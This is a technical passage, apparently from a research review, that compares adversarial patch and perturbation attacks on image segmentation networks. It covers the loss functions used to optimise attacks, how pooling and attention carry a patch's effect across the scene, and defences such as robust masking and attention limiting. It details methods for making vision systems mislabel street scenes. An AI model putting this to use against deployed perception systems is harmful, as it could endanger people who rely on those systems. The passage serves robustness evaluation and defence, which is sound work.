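For the main experiments, Mirsky used CamVid, a set of street scenes of about 360 × 480 pixels. The network combined a convolutional encoder, EfficientNet-B7, with a decoder that merges features at several scales. An attack succeeded if the network assigned the chosen class to at least 80% of the target region. Images where the region already had that class did not count.

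In the basic test, an 80 × 80 patch, just under 4% of the image, targeted a 20 × 20 region about 120 pixels away. Mirsky optimised a separate patch for each image and stopped after three minutes. The success rate was about 65% for "building" and 50% for "tree". On clean images, the network almost never predicted either class at that location.

Varying one setting at a time showed what the attack depends on:

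- **Patch size.** A patch had to be about 60 to 75 pixels wide to fool the network, and nearly every attack succeeded at a width of 100.
- **Distance.** Mirsky moved the patch from near the centre of the image, where the target was, towards the bottom right corner. The attack stayed highly effective for all classes up to about 62% of the way, after which "tree" and "sky" dropped sharply.
- **Size of the region in the loss.** The 20 × 20 region changed more reliably when the loss covered a region about three times as wide. The patch tends to extend objects already in the scene, and a wider target gives it more opportunity to do so.

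Mirsky then trained one patch per class to work on many images, at varying sizes and positions. On new images, the success rate was 98% for "tree" (misprinted in the text as 0.98%) and 25% for "building". Oddly, the "tree" patch did better on these unseen images than patches made for individual images did. Mirsky attributes this to the patch learning stronger strategies from many examples. The three-minute limit may matter as much, since many of the single-image patches were still improving when it ran out.

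In the abstract, Mirsky reports an average success rate of up to 93%. This figure is for the four best classes and depends on the network. The target region in the basic test covers only about 0.2% of the image, so these rates cannot be compared with a drop in mIoU over a whole scene.

IPatch shows that a visible patch can control labels well beyond its immediate surroundings. Nakka and Salzmann's faint perturbations failed against FCN at a distance of 50 pixels, even though their loss also concentrated on the right pixels. Mirsky's patches were less restricted in colour, and they attacked different networks and a much smaller region, so we can't attribute the longer reach to the loss alone.

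The attack also depends on the scene. It failed on a blank image, and Mirsky argues that the patch works by imitating context, just as nearby water raises a network's confidence that an object is a boat. If so, no choice of loss would give the patch much influence where the surroundings provide no useful context.

When the loss left out nearby pixels, the labels around the patch usually became visibly corrupted, which could reveal the attack. When Mirsky set the target pattern to preserve the network's original labels everywhere outside the chosen region, the patch had much less influence at a distance.

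## Do losses designed for whole-image perturbations carry over to patches?

Researchers who attack per-pixel classifiers with faint changes to the whole image have proposed more replacements for cross-entropy than patch attackers have. Their attacks mostly build on projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes signed steps, as many patch attacks do, but clips every colour value to within a small distance ε of the original after each step. Using one of their losses for a patch takes only a few lines of code, but it is less clear whether it would help.

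### How each loss weights a pixel

Let p be the probability that the network gives to a pixel's true class, so that the pixel's cross-entropy is −log p.

SegPGD, the attack by Gu and colleagues, multiplies the cross-entropy of still-correct pixels by 1 − λ and that of already-wrong pixels by λ. At step t of T,

λ = (t − 1) / 2T

λ rises from 0 to almost ½, so the attack starts with a masked loss and ends with something very close to ordinary cross-entropy. Logarithmic and exponential schedules worked about as well as this linear one, which beat the constant values of λ that Gu and colleagues tried. The protection wears off early. With two classes, a lost pixel at p = 0.01 again outweighs a confidently correct one at 0.9 once λ passes 0.09, which happens after 18% of the steps.

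*CosPGD* (2023) replaces the schedule with a weight that depends on the pixel itself. It multiplies the cross-entropy by the cosine similarity between the prediction and the label, where the label is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others:

w = p / √( Σₖ p(k)² )

This is close to 1 for a confidently correct pixel and close to 0 for a confidently misclassified one. Croce and colleagues give a different version, which applies a sigmoid to each logit separately before the comparison. If the true class has a logit of 5 and the only other class a logit of 10, the softmax version gives the pixel a weight of 0.007 and the sigmoid version gives it 0.70, which barely suppresses it.

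Croce and colleagues' own attacks include a masked cross-entropy, which drops every already-wrong pixel, and a class-balanced form aimed at mIoU. The balanced form relies on an inequality. If TP, FP and FN are the true positives, false positives and false negatives for a class, and N is the number of pixels that belong to it, then

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN) ≤ TP / (TP + FN) = TP / N

In the earlier example with 1,000 sign pixels, the intersection over union was 0.75, and this upper bound is 0.90. Averaging the bound over classes shows that mIoU can't exceed the network's mean per-class pixel accuracy. Each correct pixel contributes to that mean in proportion to 1/N, so the balanced loss multiplies each pixel's masked cross-entropy by 1/N. Croce and colleagues count N on the training images to avoid using information from the test set.

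Their other loss is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the prediction and the label. It takes the average of the two distributions, measures the Kullback-Leibler divergence of each from that average, and halves the sum. The result never exceeds log 2. The size of its derivative with respect to the true-class logit is

½ p (1 − p) log( (1 + p) / p )

This is about 0.034 at p = 0.9, 0.137 at p = 0.5 and 0.023 at p = 0.01. Jensen-Shannon therefore gives the most weight to pixels with intermediate p, whereas cross-entropy gives the most to pixels with low p.

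In *Uncertainty-weighted Loss Functions for Improved Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, Maag and Fischer (2023) tried two ways of weighting each pixel's loss. The first multiplies the pixel's cross-entropy by exp(E), where E = −Σ p(k) log p(k) is the entropy of the predicted class probabilities p(k) and measures how uncertain the network is. The second drops a pixel from the loss only when the network gives a wrong class a probability of at least 75%. Pixels that are only just misclassified stay in the loss, which makes them less likely to return to the correct class.

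Matyasko and colleagues use the Tsallis cross-entropy, which multiplies the ordinary gradient by p^(1−q). For q below 1, the weight peaks near

p* = (1 − q) / (2 − q)

so the attacker can choose which pixels to favour. Setting q = −1 puts the peak at 0.67, and q = −8 puts it at 0.9. No single q worked best across networks and data sets, so they start below zero and raise q towards 1, where the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy.

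The table gives the resulting weight on the true-class logit with two classes. These weights come from gradients that hold the CosPGD and entropy factors constant. Only the proportions within a row matter, because a signed step doesn't depend on the overall scale.

| Loss | Confidently correct, p = 0.9 | About to flip, p = 0.5 | Lost, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
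| SegPGD, first step | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| SegPGD, halfway | 0.075 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| CosPGD (softmax) | 0.099 | 0.35 | 0.010 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.034 | 0.137 | 0.023 |
| Entropy weighting | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| 75% cut-off | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Tsallis, q = −1 | 0.081 | 0.125 | 0.0001 |

Entropy weighting does little to fix the problem, since a lost pixel still counts more than seven times as much as a confidently correct one. Maag and Fischer indeed found that the 75% cut-off generally worked better and that combining the two brought no further gain. The other losses deal with lost pixels, but every loss in the table except Tsallis gives a confident pixel at 0.9 less than 30% of the weight of one about to flip.

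### The comparison at 300 iterations

Croce and colleagues ran CosPGD, SegPGD and their own three losses for 300 iterations each. The table shows pixel accuracy under attack on Pascal VOC photographs. The first three rows are for a UPerNet with ordinary training, which labels 93.4% of pixels correctly without an attack. The PSPNet was trained with DDC-AT, a 2021 method for training networks to resist attacks. The last three rows are for a UPerNet that Croce and colleagues trained to resist attacks.

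| Network | Largest change | CosPGD | SegPGD | Jensen-Shannon | Masked | Balanced | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPerNet, ordinary | 0.25/255 | 76.6% | 74.0% | 72.4% | 71.2% | 76.6% | 70.0% |
| UPerNet, ordinary | 0.5/255 | 46.9% | 43.0% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 37.9% | 31.1% |
| UPerNet, ordinary | 1/255 | 17.2% | 12.9% | 8.2% | 5.9% | 6.9% | 4.9% |
| PSPNet, DDC-AT | 2/255 | 7.1% | 3.9% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
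| UPerNet, resistant | 4/255 | 89.0% | 88.7% | 88.7% | 89.2% | 90.4% | 88.6% |
| UPerNet, resistant | 8/255 | 77.8% | 74.2% | 73.9% | 74.0% | 77.4% | 71.7% |
| UPerNet, resistant | 12/255 | 56.6% | 45.3% | 38.6% | 31.5% | 36.9% | 28.1% |

The ensemble, called SEA, runs all three of the new losses and keeps the most damaging result for each image, so it uses 900 iterations instead of 300. The balanced loss looks weak in this table because it is designed to lower a different score, mIoU. At 0.5/255 on the ordinary UPerNet, it reduced mIoU to 0.10, compared with 0.13 for the masked loss, and it gave the lowest mIoU of the five single attacks in 15 of 18 settings.

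These figures don't isolate the effect of the loss, because Croce and colleagues also varied the optimiser. They ran CosPGD and SegPGD with plain PGD and a fixed step size, but ran their own losses with APGD, which adjusts its step size during the attack. They also let their own attacks start with twice the permitted change and tightened the limit in two stages, which lowered accuracy for nearly every loss they tried it on, most of all at 12/255. The fixed step sizes may also have weakened CosPGD and SegPGD. Croce and colleagues tuned them at 4/255 and 8/255 and extrapolated the rest, and at 0.5/255 a single step covers almost half of the permitted change. Some of the ten-point gap between SegPGD and the masked loss at 0.5/255 could come from the optimiser.

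The version of CosPGD also matters here, since Croce and colleagues had to reimplement it and describe its weight with a sigmoid. A later benchmark, *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), still calls CosPGD the state-of-the-art attack for pixel-wise prediction and describes its weight as a comparison of two distributions, the kind of output a softmax produces.

Maag and Fischer made a cleaner comparison, because they changed only the loss inside existing attacks. Their 75% cut-off raised the share of mislabelled pixels by up to 62.5 percentage points with PGD. Part of this gain reflects ordinary PGD's poor results on Cityscapes. It often made the network predict the same wrong class for the whole image, and when that failed, few pixels changed label.

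### When does masking beat smooth weighting?

Croce and colleagues conjecture about why their two best losses for pixel accuracy suit different sizes of permitted change. They suggest that when the permitted change is large, the attack pushes misclassified pixels so far past the decision boundary that they rarely revert, so the loss can safely mask them out and focus on the rest. When the permitted change is small, most misclassified pixels stay close to the boundary, and a loss that keeps some weight on them does better.

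The resistant UPerNet fits this well. Jensen-Shannon leads by half a point at 4/255, the two losses tie at 8/255, and the mask loss leads by seven points at 12/255. The half-point lead is small, but repeated runs at 4/255 differed by only about 0.2 points.

The ordinary UPerNet is harder to explain. The mask already does better at 0.25/255, although the network still labels more than 70% of pixels correctly, about the same share as the resistant network at 8/255. The number of wrong pixels therefore can't determine whether the mask does better. The conjecture could still hold if the ordinary network is more confident in its wrong labels, but Croce and colleagues don't report that confidence.

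### How a weak loss makes a network look robust

A network's accuracy under an attack is only an upper limit on its accuracy under the best possible attack. If the attack uses its steps on pixels the network already misclassifies, this limit stays high and the network looks more robust than it is.

The measured robustness of the DDC-AT version of PSPNet depended heavily on the attack. Gu and colleagues attacked it with ordinary PGD at 8/255 on Pascal VOC and measured an mIoU of 0.28 after 10 steps and 0.11 after 100. Croce and colleagues brought it to zero with 300 steps of the Jensen-Shannon or masked loss, while CosPGD reduced it to 0.03. The two groups prepared their images somewhat differently, but hardly enough to explain the drop to zero.

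SegPGD itself then led to the same mistake. Gu and colleagues used it to train a more resistant PSPNet, which kept an mIoU of about 0.17 on Pascal VOC after 100 steps of SegPGD. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) retrained such networks with the published code because the originals weren't available. They ran ten different attacks on every image and kept the strongest result. The mIoU fell below 0.001, as it did for every network trained on an equal mix of clean and attacked images. Networks trained only on attacked images kept some accuracy under attack. Of these, Croce and colleagues' networks, which started from image classifiers that already resisted attacks, did almost as well on clean images as ordinary networks, while those trained by Halmosi and colleagues did much worse.

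The usual mIoU pools each class's pixels over all images, so large objects dominate it. Halmosi and colleagues also computed mIoU for each image and averaged the results, which gives small objects more influence. Under the ten attacks, one of Croce and colleagues' resistant networks kept 71% of its pixel labels, but its per-image average mIoU for foreground classes fell from 0.43 to 0.08. The attacks had removed small objects, such as distant birds, and left the large ones mostly in place.

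No single attack was strongest everywhere. The table gives the image-by-image mIoU for DeepLabV3 on Cityscapes after some of the individual attacks. The last two columns are for networks trained only on attacked images, one using PGD and the other SegPGD.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Trained with PGD | Trained with SegPGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.512 | 0.334 | 0.327 |
| Cross-entropy with Adam | 0.014 | 0.207 | 0.231 |
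| Cosine similarity with Adam | 0.000 | 0.226 | 0.254 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.007 | 0.172 | 0.251 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0.015 | 0.181 | 0.262 |
| Best of all ten | 0.000 | 0.159 | 0.218 |

Plain cross-entropy was the strongest single attack on the network in the last column. Across all six versions of DeepLabV3 that Halmosi and colleagues list, it beat the masked loss three times and lost three times, though several of those differences are tiny. These results count against the view that cross-entropy is always the wrong choice. When Matyasko and colleagues used the same optimiser for all losses, cross-entropy came last almost every time. Its stronger results here are therefore probably due to Adam, which Halmosi and colleagues used for cross-entropy but not for the other two losses. The choice of optimiser can evidently matter as much as the choice of loss. This is relevant to patch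 attacks because Nesti and colleagues also used Adam.

### What changes for a patch

A patch attacker can change each colour value in the patch far more than a whole-image attacker can, but has far less influence over most outputs. These differences favour opposite choices of loss.

Because its colours are unconstrained, a patch can cause the pixels around it to be misclassified by a wide margin. By Croce and colleagues' reasoning, a mask suits those pixels. Pixels at the edge of the affected area are only just misclassified, and smooth weighting suits them better. A whole-image attack produces mostly one kind of pixel or the other, depending on ε, but a patch attack produces both at once, so the conjecture doesn't settle which loss is better for patches. The 75% cut-off looks like a sensible compromise, because it ignores the pixels misclassified by a wide margin and keeps the marginal ones.

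The weak response of distant outputs is a bigger obstacle. In a whole-image attack, the attacker can change input pixels near every output, so the loss weights largely determine which outputs the attack focuses on. In a patch attack, the Jacobian gives nearby outputs more influence on the gradient, whichever loss is used. The earlier example of three pixels at 5, 10 and 15 positions from a patch value shows how the two effects combine. The nearest pixel has flipped, the middle one is almost undecided, and the farthest is still classified correctly with high confidence.

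| Loss | Share of gradient, 5 away (p = 0.01) | 10 away (p = 0.52) | 15 away (p = 0.87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 87% | 13% | 0.5% |
| SegPGD, halfway | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 35% | 62% | 3% |
| CosPGD (softmax) | 8% | 87% | 5% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0% | 96% | 4% |
| Tsallis, q = −1 | 0.2% | 90% | 10% |
| Tsallis, q = −8 | 0% | 21% | 79% |

Jensen-Shannon gives the lost pixel about a sixth of the weight of the undecided one, but the lost pixel responds three times as strongly to the patch and so keeps a third of the gradient. Down-weighting that is adequate for a whole-image perturbation can therefore be too mild for a patch. Switching from cross-entropy to almost any of the other losses helps only a little with the farthest pixel. A strongly negative q shifts the gradient outwards, but nearly every step may then go towards pixels that the patch can't flip. Matyasko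 and colleagues chose their schedule for q on whole-image attacks, and a patch would probably need a different one.

SegPGD's weights also depend on the iteration number rather than the attack's progress, which is reasonable when most pixels are wrong by the end. But suppose a patch has flipped only 15% of the labels by its last step, with a true-class probability p of 0.01 at those pixels and 0.9 everywhere else. SegPGD then treats both groups alike, and the already-wrong pixels carry 64% of the total weight even before the Jacobian adds to it. Nesti and colleagues' adaptive rule would give the still-correct pixels 85% of the update.

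Jensen-Shannon is also a risky choice for targeted patches. A targeted attack minimises the divergence from the desired label, so the gradient fades where the desired class has a probability near zero, which is where the attack has yet to succeed. At a probability of 0.001, the derivative is about 0.003, compared with almost 1 for targeted cross-entropy. Croce and colleagues used the loss this way to turn whole scenes into "grass" or "sky" on an ordinary network, but they could alter every input pixel. A patch that has to change the network's confident predictions in a distant region would start with almost no gradient from this loss.

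The class-balanced mask seems the easiest of these losses to justify for patches, because patch studies usually report mIoU. It would direct more of the gradient towards rare classes such as traffic signs, but it can't help with a sign that the patch doesn't reach.

### What tests on patches exist

No published study appears to compare SegPGD, CosPGD, Jensen-Shannon, masked and uncertainty-weighted losses on patches under the same conditions. Recent work on the losses, such as Matyasko and colleagues (2026), perturbs the whole image. The recent patch studies by Shekhar and colleagues and by Aggarwal and colleagues don't isolate the effect of the loss.

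The best evidence is Nesti and colleagues' test on ICNet, in which the equivalent of a mask (γ = 1) beat cross-entropy. This supports using masking for patches, but the result comes from only one network. For Jensen-Shannon and CosPGD, the only evidence is reasoning from their formulas.

Until someone runs the comparison, a small drop in mIoU from a patch is weak evidence that a network resists patches. The drops that Nesti et al. and Shekhar et al. measured on ICNet differ threefold for patches of nearly the same area.

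Maag and Fischer came closest to comparing one of the newer losses with a patch. They changed the same number of pixels as Nesti and colleagues' patch, but scattered them at random over the image and optimised them with the 75% cut-off. The scattered pixels changed more labels than the patch once each could change by 16 of the 255 brightness steps on DDRNet, or 32 on BiSeNet. Maag and Fischer say the two attacks aren't comparable, because theirs targets one known image and the patch has to work despite changes of position and scale. Scattering also puts altered pixels close to almost every output, which removes the limitation that makes patches difficult.

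## How does architecture determine how far a patch can reach?

An image-level classifier assigns one label to the whole image, so a patch has to outweigh the rest of the image in the final decision, not change labels at distant locations. How easily it can do so depends on how the network combines information from different parts of the image.

Convolutional classifiers such as ResNet-50 end with a coarse grid of local features, each a list of numbers describing one area of the image. The network averages these features over the grid and turns the average into logits. Both operations are linear, so computing logits at each grid position and then averaging them gives the same result. *PatchGuard* uses these local logits to examine what a patch does inside ResNet-50, with patches covering 3% of each image in ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

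| Images | Wrong local predictions, clean | Wrong local predictions, attacked | Wrong final labels, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 59.9% | 84.4% | 99.9% |
| ImageNette | 15.3% | 56.4% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 27.0% | 67.0% | 95.5% |

A patch does damage partly because the receptive field is large. Each local feature in ResNet-50 depends on a region of 483 × 483 pixels, which covers all of a 224 × 224 image wherever the feature is, although the effective receptive field is much smaller.

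The receptive field only partly explains how far a patch can reach. On ImageNette, about 44% of the local predictions were still correct under attack, yet the final label was almost always wrong. *PatchGuard* found extremely large local logits for the wrong class. These changed the label because a plain average doesn't limit how much each position contributes. Suppose a network has 49 grid positions, and 39 of them favour "banana" over "toaster" by 4 logits each, or 156 in total. If the patch controls the other ten, it can change the label by making "toaster" lead by an average of just over 15.6 logits at those positions.

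### Small receptive fields and robust masking

The defence in *PatchGuard* addresses both weaknesses. It builds on BagNet, a version of ResNet-50 that replaces some 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters. A 1 × 1 filter doesn't mix neighbouring positions, so the receptive field shrinks to 17 × 17 pixels in the main version. The network produces a 26 × 26 grid of local features, spaced 8 pixels apart in the image. A patch covering 2% of the image is about 32 pixels wide and can affect at most 6 × 6 of these features, or 5% of the grid.

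Those 36 features could still dominate an average, so the defence replaces the average with a procedure called robust masking. For each class, it does the following:

1. Set all negative local logits to zero.
2. Slide a 6 × 6 window over the grid and find the place where the class has the most evidence, meaning the largest sum of local logits.
3. Delete that window and add up what remains.

The classifier predicts the class with the highest remaining total. Let t be the evidence for "toaster" outside the area the patch can touch, and e the evidence the patch creates inside it. If the deleted window coincides with the patch's area, e disappears. If the window is somewhere else, deleting it removes at least as much evidence for "toaster" as the patch added. The same reasoning covers a partial overlap. The remaining total for "toaster" therefore never exceeds t.

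The attacker can still erase the true class's evidence within the patch's area, and the masking step removes a second window of that evidence. If the true class scores highest after both removals for every possible patch position, no patch of that size can change the label, whichever loss function the attacker used.

On ImageNette, the guarantee covers 86.7% of images for a 2% patch, and accuracy on clean images is 95.0%. Without masking, clean accuracy is 95.5%, but the guarantee covers no images. The result shows that small receptive fields are not enough for a proof if the network simply averages, although an attacker may still fail on images without a guarantee.

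The defense reduces clean accuracy more on the full ImageNet, where an ordinary ResNet-50 labels 76.1% of clean images correctly and the defended network labels 54.6% correctly, with a guarantee for 26.0%. Shrinking the receptive field also doesn't always increase the share of images with a guarantee. On ImageNette, fields of 33, 17 and 9 pixels gave guarantees for 86.0%, 86.7% and 82.8% of images. A smaller field limits the attacker to fewer features, but each feature also contains less information about the object.

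### How context crosses the image

A per-pixel classifier has no final average over the whole grid, so extreme values near the patch don't automatically affect labels elsewhere. But designers often add context modules that give each position information about the rest of the scene, because a small area of grey could be road, pavement or wall. Through these modules, the patch can also affect distant outputs.

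Global pooling gives every output the same image-wide average, so the patch's effect on that average reaches all outputs equally, regardless of distance. Pyramid pooling, used in PSPNet, also averages over smaller regions of several sizes. If the patch changes a feature by v over a share a of the grid, the global average changes by a · v, or about v/26 for a patch covering 3.8% of the grid. This dilution may not protect the network, because averaging doesn't limit how large v can be. Averages over smaller regions dilute the patch less but pass its effect only to outputs in the same region.

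Attention lets each position choose where its information comes from. As Yuan and colleagues set it out, the network computes three lists of numbers for every position: a query q, a key k and a value v. Position i then receives

yᵢ = Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ · vⱼ, with Mᵢⱼ = softmax over j of ( qᵢ · kⱼ / √d )

where d is the length of a key. The weights M depend on the image, so a patch can increase its own. Suppose that there are 1,000 positions and that all the scores inside the softmax are 0 except the one for a position under the patch. If that score is also 0, the position gets 0.1% of the weight. At a score of 7 it gets 52%, and at 10 it gets 96%.

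In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) identified a weakness of attention in image-level classifiers and object detectors, which is that a patch can draw every query's attention to a single key it controls. In the example above, this leaves the patch's influence on a distant position almost undiluted.

### Fooling objects from a distance

The most systematic test of context modules is *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*. Its attack on moving objects, described earlier, changes only the static parts of the image, aiming to have the objects labelled as the nearest background. The paper's slides list road, buildings, vegetation and sky among the static classes, and people, riders and vehicles as the moving ones. The loss rewards the new labels on the objects and penalises any change of label elsewhere.

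The attack succeeded on 29% of the object pixels for FCN and 85% for both PSPNet and PSANet when it could alter the entire static area, but no colour value by more than 0.01. The table extends the earlier distance test from FCN and PSANet to all five networks.

| Network | Source of context | Clean mIoU | Success at 50 pixels | At 100 pixels | At 150 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | ordinary convolution | 0.66 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
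| DRN | dilated convolution | 0.64 | 22% | 3% | 1% |
| PSPNet | pyramid pooling | 0.73 | 73% | 60% | 23% |
| DANet | attention | 0.67 | 81% | 43% | 10% |
| PSANet | attention | 0.72 | 71% | 65% | 47% |

Nakka and Salzmann conclude that more accurate networks are more sensitive to these attacks, but in their table a network's use of context predicts vulnerability better than accuracy does. DANet is hardly more accurate than FCN, yet the attack succeeded on 81% of its object pixels at a distance of 50 pixels, compared with 2% for FCN. DRN is less accurate than FCN and still more vulnerable.

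All the networks except DRN share the same ResNet backbone, the part that extracts features, which makes this one of the better-controlled comparisons. But the control is imperfect because Nakka and Salzmann used publicly available models instead of training them all with the same procedure.

FCN's resistance also doesn't seem to be due to a tiny perturbation budget. Nakka and Salzmann describe their perturbations as imperceptible, but in the distance test the attack could take 100 steps of 0.005, enough to move a colour value by half its range if every step went the same way.

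In a further experiment, they let the optimisation choose where to attack. They divided the static area into blocks of 60 × 120 pixels and added a penalty to the loss:

λ · Σₜ ‖Mₜ ⊙ δ‖₂

Mₜ selects block t and δ is the perturbation. The penalty sums the norms of the blocks rather than their squares, so it pushes whole blocks to zero instead of weakening all of them a little. Nakka and Salzmann kept the strongest blocks, up to 5% of the static area, and optimised those again without the penalty. The attack then succeeded on 44% of the object pixels for PSANet, 21% for PSPNet and DANet, 4.5% for DRN and 1% for FCN.

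The test closest to a reusable patch used a single perturbation placed at the centre of every image. On FCN, its effect stayed local at every size. When it covered 1% of the image, it changed 37% of PSANet's labels but no more than 4% for any other network. At 9%, it changed 90% for PSANet, 83% for PSPNet, 42% for DANet and 28% for DRN. PSPNet's rise from 3% to 83% is consistent with pooling, because a larger patch makes up a larger share of the average.

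Context doesn't always help the attacker, though. On Pascal VOC photographs, the smallest perturbation changed 6% of FCN's labels and 4% of PSANet's. PSANet became clearly more vulnerable than FCN only when the perturbation covered 4% of the image.

### Are convolutional networks local and transformers global?

Shekhar and colleagues concluded from their example images that patches act locally on convolutional networks and globally on transformers. PSANet is a counterexample because it adds attention to a convolutional backbone. The results with visible patches don't fit this pattern either. The first four rows below are for 200 × 400 patches that Nesti and colleagues optimised without EOT, and the rest are for Shekhar and colleagues' 200 × 200 patches. In every case, the attacker optimised the patch on the network being tested.

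| Network | mIoU, random patch | mIoU, optimised patch | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet (Nesti) | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| DDRNet (Nesti) | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| BiSeNet (Nesti) | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| PSPNet (Nesti) | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| ICNet (Shekhar) | 0.656 | 0.620 | 0.04 |
| BiSeNetV1 (Shekhar) | 0.711 | 0.651 | 0.06 |
| PIDNet-S (Shekhar) | 0.865 | 0.779 | 0.09 |
| PIDNet-L (Shekhar) | 0.900 | 0.791 | 0.11 |
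| PIDNet-M (Shekhar) | 0.862 | 0.732 | 0.13 |
| SegFormer (Shekhar) | 0.812 | 0.449 | 0.36 |
| BiSeNetV2 (Shekhar) | 0.684 | 0.299 | 0.39 |

PSPNet, a convolutional network without attention, had the worst result. Its mIoU fell to zero, so the patch's effect was probably not local. Nesti and colleagues also report a mean accuracy over classes of 0.05 for PSPNet. A network that gave every pixel the same label would score 1/19, or about 0.05, on the 19 classes of Cityscapes, and its mIoU would be close to zero if that class was rare. The patch may therefore have caused PSPNet to label almost the whole scene as a single class.

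PSPNet, ICNet and DDRNet all score 0.78 or 0.79 on clean images, so accuracy doesn't explain why PSPNet did so much worse than the other two. Differences in training might explain it, because Nesti and colleagues used the weights that each network's developers had published.

Which network is more robust also depends on the attack. With 300 × 600 patches and no EOT, DDRNet's mIoU fell by 0.56 from the random-patch baseline and ICNet's by 0.32. With EOT, DDRNet's fell by 0.20 and ICNet's by 0.22.

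In Shekhar and colleagues' test, the convolutional BiSeNetV2 lost slightly more performance than SegFormer, even though the procedure favoured the attack on SegFormer. The SegFormer patch received about 44,600 updates, three times as many as the others, because the researchers trained it on one image at a time instead of six.

BiSeNetV1's mIoU fell by 0.06 in Shekhar and colleagues' test, but by 0.40 in Nesti and colleagues' test of the same version. Much of the gap comes from differences between the attacks. The closest match in patch area, Nesti and colleagues' 150 × 300 patch with EOT, lowered BiSeNet's mIoU by 0.18, three times the fall in Shekhar and colleagues' test. The same two attacks also differed by a factor of about three on ICNet, so Shekhar and colleagues' attack seems to have been weaker on both networks. BiSeNet lost more than ICNet under either attack.

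BiSeNetV2 lost more than six times as much as BiSeNetV1, and this difference is harder to attribute to the experimental setup. The weights for both came from the same code repository, both networks faced the same attack, and their random-patch scores are close. The gap between them is 0.32, about the same as the gap between SegFormer and ICNet, the convolutional network that lost least.

Context modules can explain this only in part. Both versions of BiSeNet feed a global average back into their features, and ICNet, DDRNet and PIDNet all use some form of pyramid pooling, so having a context module doesn't determine how badly a network fails. The damage may depend on how strongly the final labels depend on the module and how much the patch can change it, but neither study measured this.

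One could test whether the pooling module carries a patch's effect to distant labels by running the network on a patched image, but with the pooled features replaced by those from the clean version of the same image. If the distant labels recovered, the pooling module must have carried the effect.

### Attention on both sides of the divide

Yuan and colleagues provide a more direct test, because their networks include a convolutional one with attention and a transformer-like one without it. They placed a 150 × 150 patch in the lower right corner of images from ADE20K, which has 150 classes. The attacker tried to make the network output a false label map that replaced each class in the scene with one absent from it. The last column gives the mIoU between the network's output and that false map, so a higher value means a more successful attack.

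| Network (output module / backbone) | Attention | Match with the false map |
|---|---|---|
| UPerNet / ConvNeXt | none | 5.9% |
| FCN / ResNet-101 | none | 7.0% |
| FPN / PoolFormer | none | 9.6% |
| UPerNet / Swin | within local windows | 20.8% |
| Nonlocal / ResNet-50 | global | 40.4% |
| UPerNet / DeiT | global | 79.2% |

PoolFormer is laid out like a transformer but uses local pooling instead of attention, and it resisted the attack about as well as the convolutional networks did. The attack was several times as successful against the Nonlocal network, which has a convolutional backbone followed by global attention. In this table, vulnerability is associated with attention rather than with the family of the backbone.

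Yuan and colleagues link this to the effective receptive field, which was small for ConvNeXt, moderate for a Swin network and almost as large as the image for a network with global attention. The three UPerNet rows are the best comparison because they share an output module. The DeiT version scored 45.4% on clean images and the Swin version 47.6%, so greater accuracy doesn't explain DeiT's weakness. But the backbones also differ in ways other than attention range, including their training.

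UPerNet's output module contains pyramid pooling, so the low figure for the ConvNeXt version seems to conflict with PSPNet's collapse. A difference in the attacker's goals may explain this. A global average sends the same signal to every position, which helps an attacker turn a whole scene into one class but helps much less when the attacker wants a different label in each place. Attention can give each position a different mixture of information. No one seems to have tested this explanation.

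In an untargeted attack on Cityscapes with a 100 × 100 patch, the Nonlocal network's mIoU fell from 76.1% to 25.5% and SegFormer's from 78.6% to 23.6%. The Nonlocal network applies global attention after a convolutional backbone, and the backbone thus gave hardly any protection. The two Swin networks, which use local attention, fell to 35.6% and 37.8%. All four networks scored between 76% and 79% before the attack, but Yuan and colleagues give no random-patch baseline.

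Wide attention isn't a weakness against every attack. Yuan and colleagues cite earlier work on image-level classifiers in which global attention was more robust than local attention to changes spread over the whole image. They suggest that a network choosing one label can use other parts of the picture when one part is disturbed. A per-pixel classifier has to label every part, and information from the patch can make it mislabel parts it would otherwise have labeled correctly.

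### Limiting attention

Comparing different networks always leaves other differences in play. Yuan and colleagues' defence avoids most of this problem, because it changes only the attention inside a given network. Its main part limits the weight that any single position can receive. If A is a score before the softmax, the defence replaces it with

A′ = ½ · ( A / (1 + |A|) + 1 ) · log( (N − 1) · T / (1 − T) )

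where N is the number of positions and T the largest weight allowed. Whatever the value of A, the new score lies between 0 and the logarithm on the right. With N = 1,000 and T = 0.3, that ceiling is about 6.1. If one position reaches the ceiling and all the others are at 0, its weight is exactly 0.3.

A second part randomly drops half of the attention weights during both training and inference. The table shows the effect of each part on SegFormer with ADE20K images.

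| Version of SegFormer | Clean mIoU | Match with the false map |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.3% | 49.3% |
| Random dropping only | 48.4% | 46.8% |
| Limited weights only | 48.1% | 34.1% |
| Both | 48.3% | 33.7% |

Clean accuracy barely changed, and the attack was the same in every row. This is the strongest evidence so far that attention itself carries the patch's influence. The defence worked even better on the Nonlocal network, where the match with the false map fell from 40.4% to 14.6%.

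Its protection is far from complete. In the untargeted test on Cityscapes, it raised SegFormer's mIoU under attack from 23.6% to 32.7%, compared with 78.0% on clean images. One likely reason is that the limit applies to each position separately, and a patch usually covers many. In the example with 1,000 positions, ten positions at the ceiling would together receive 81% of the weight.

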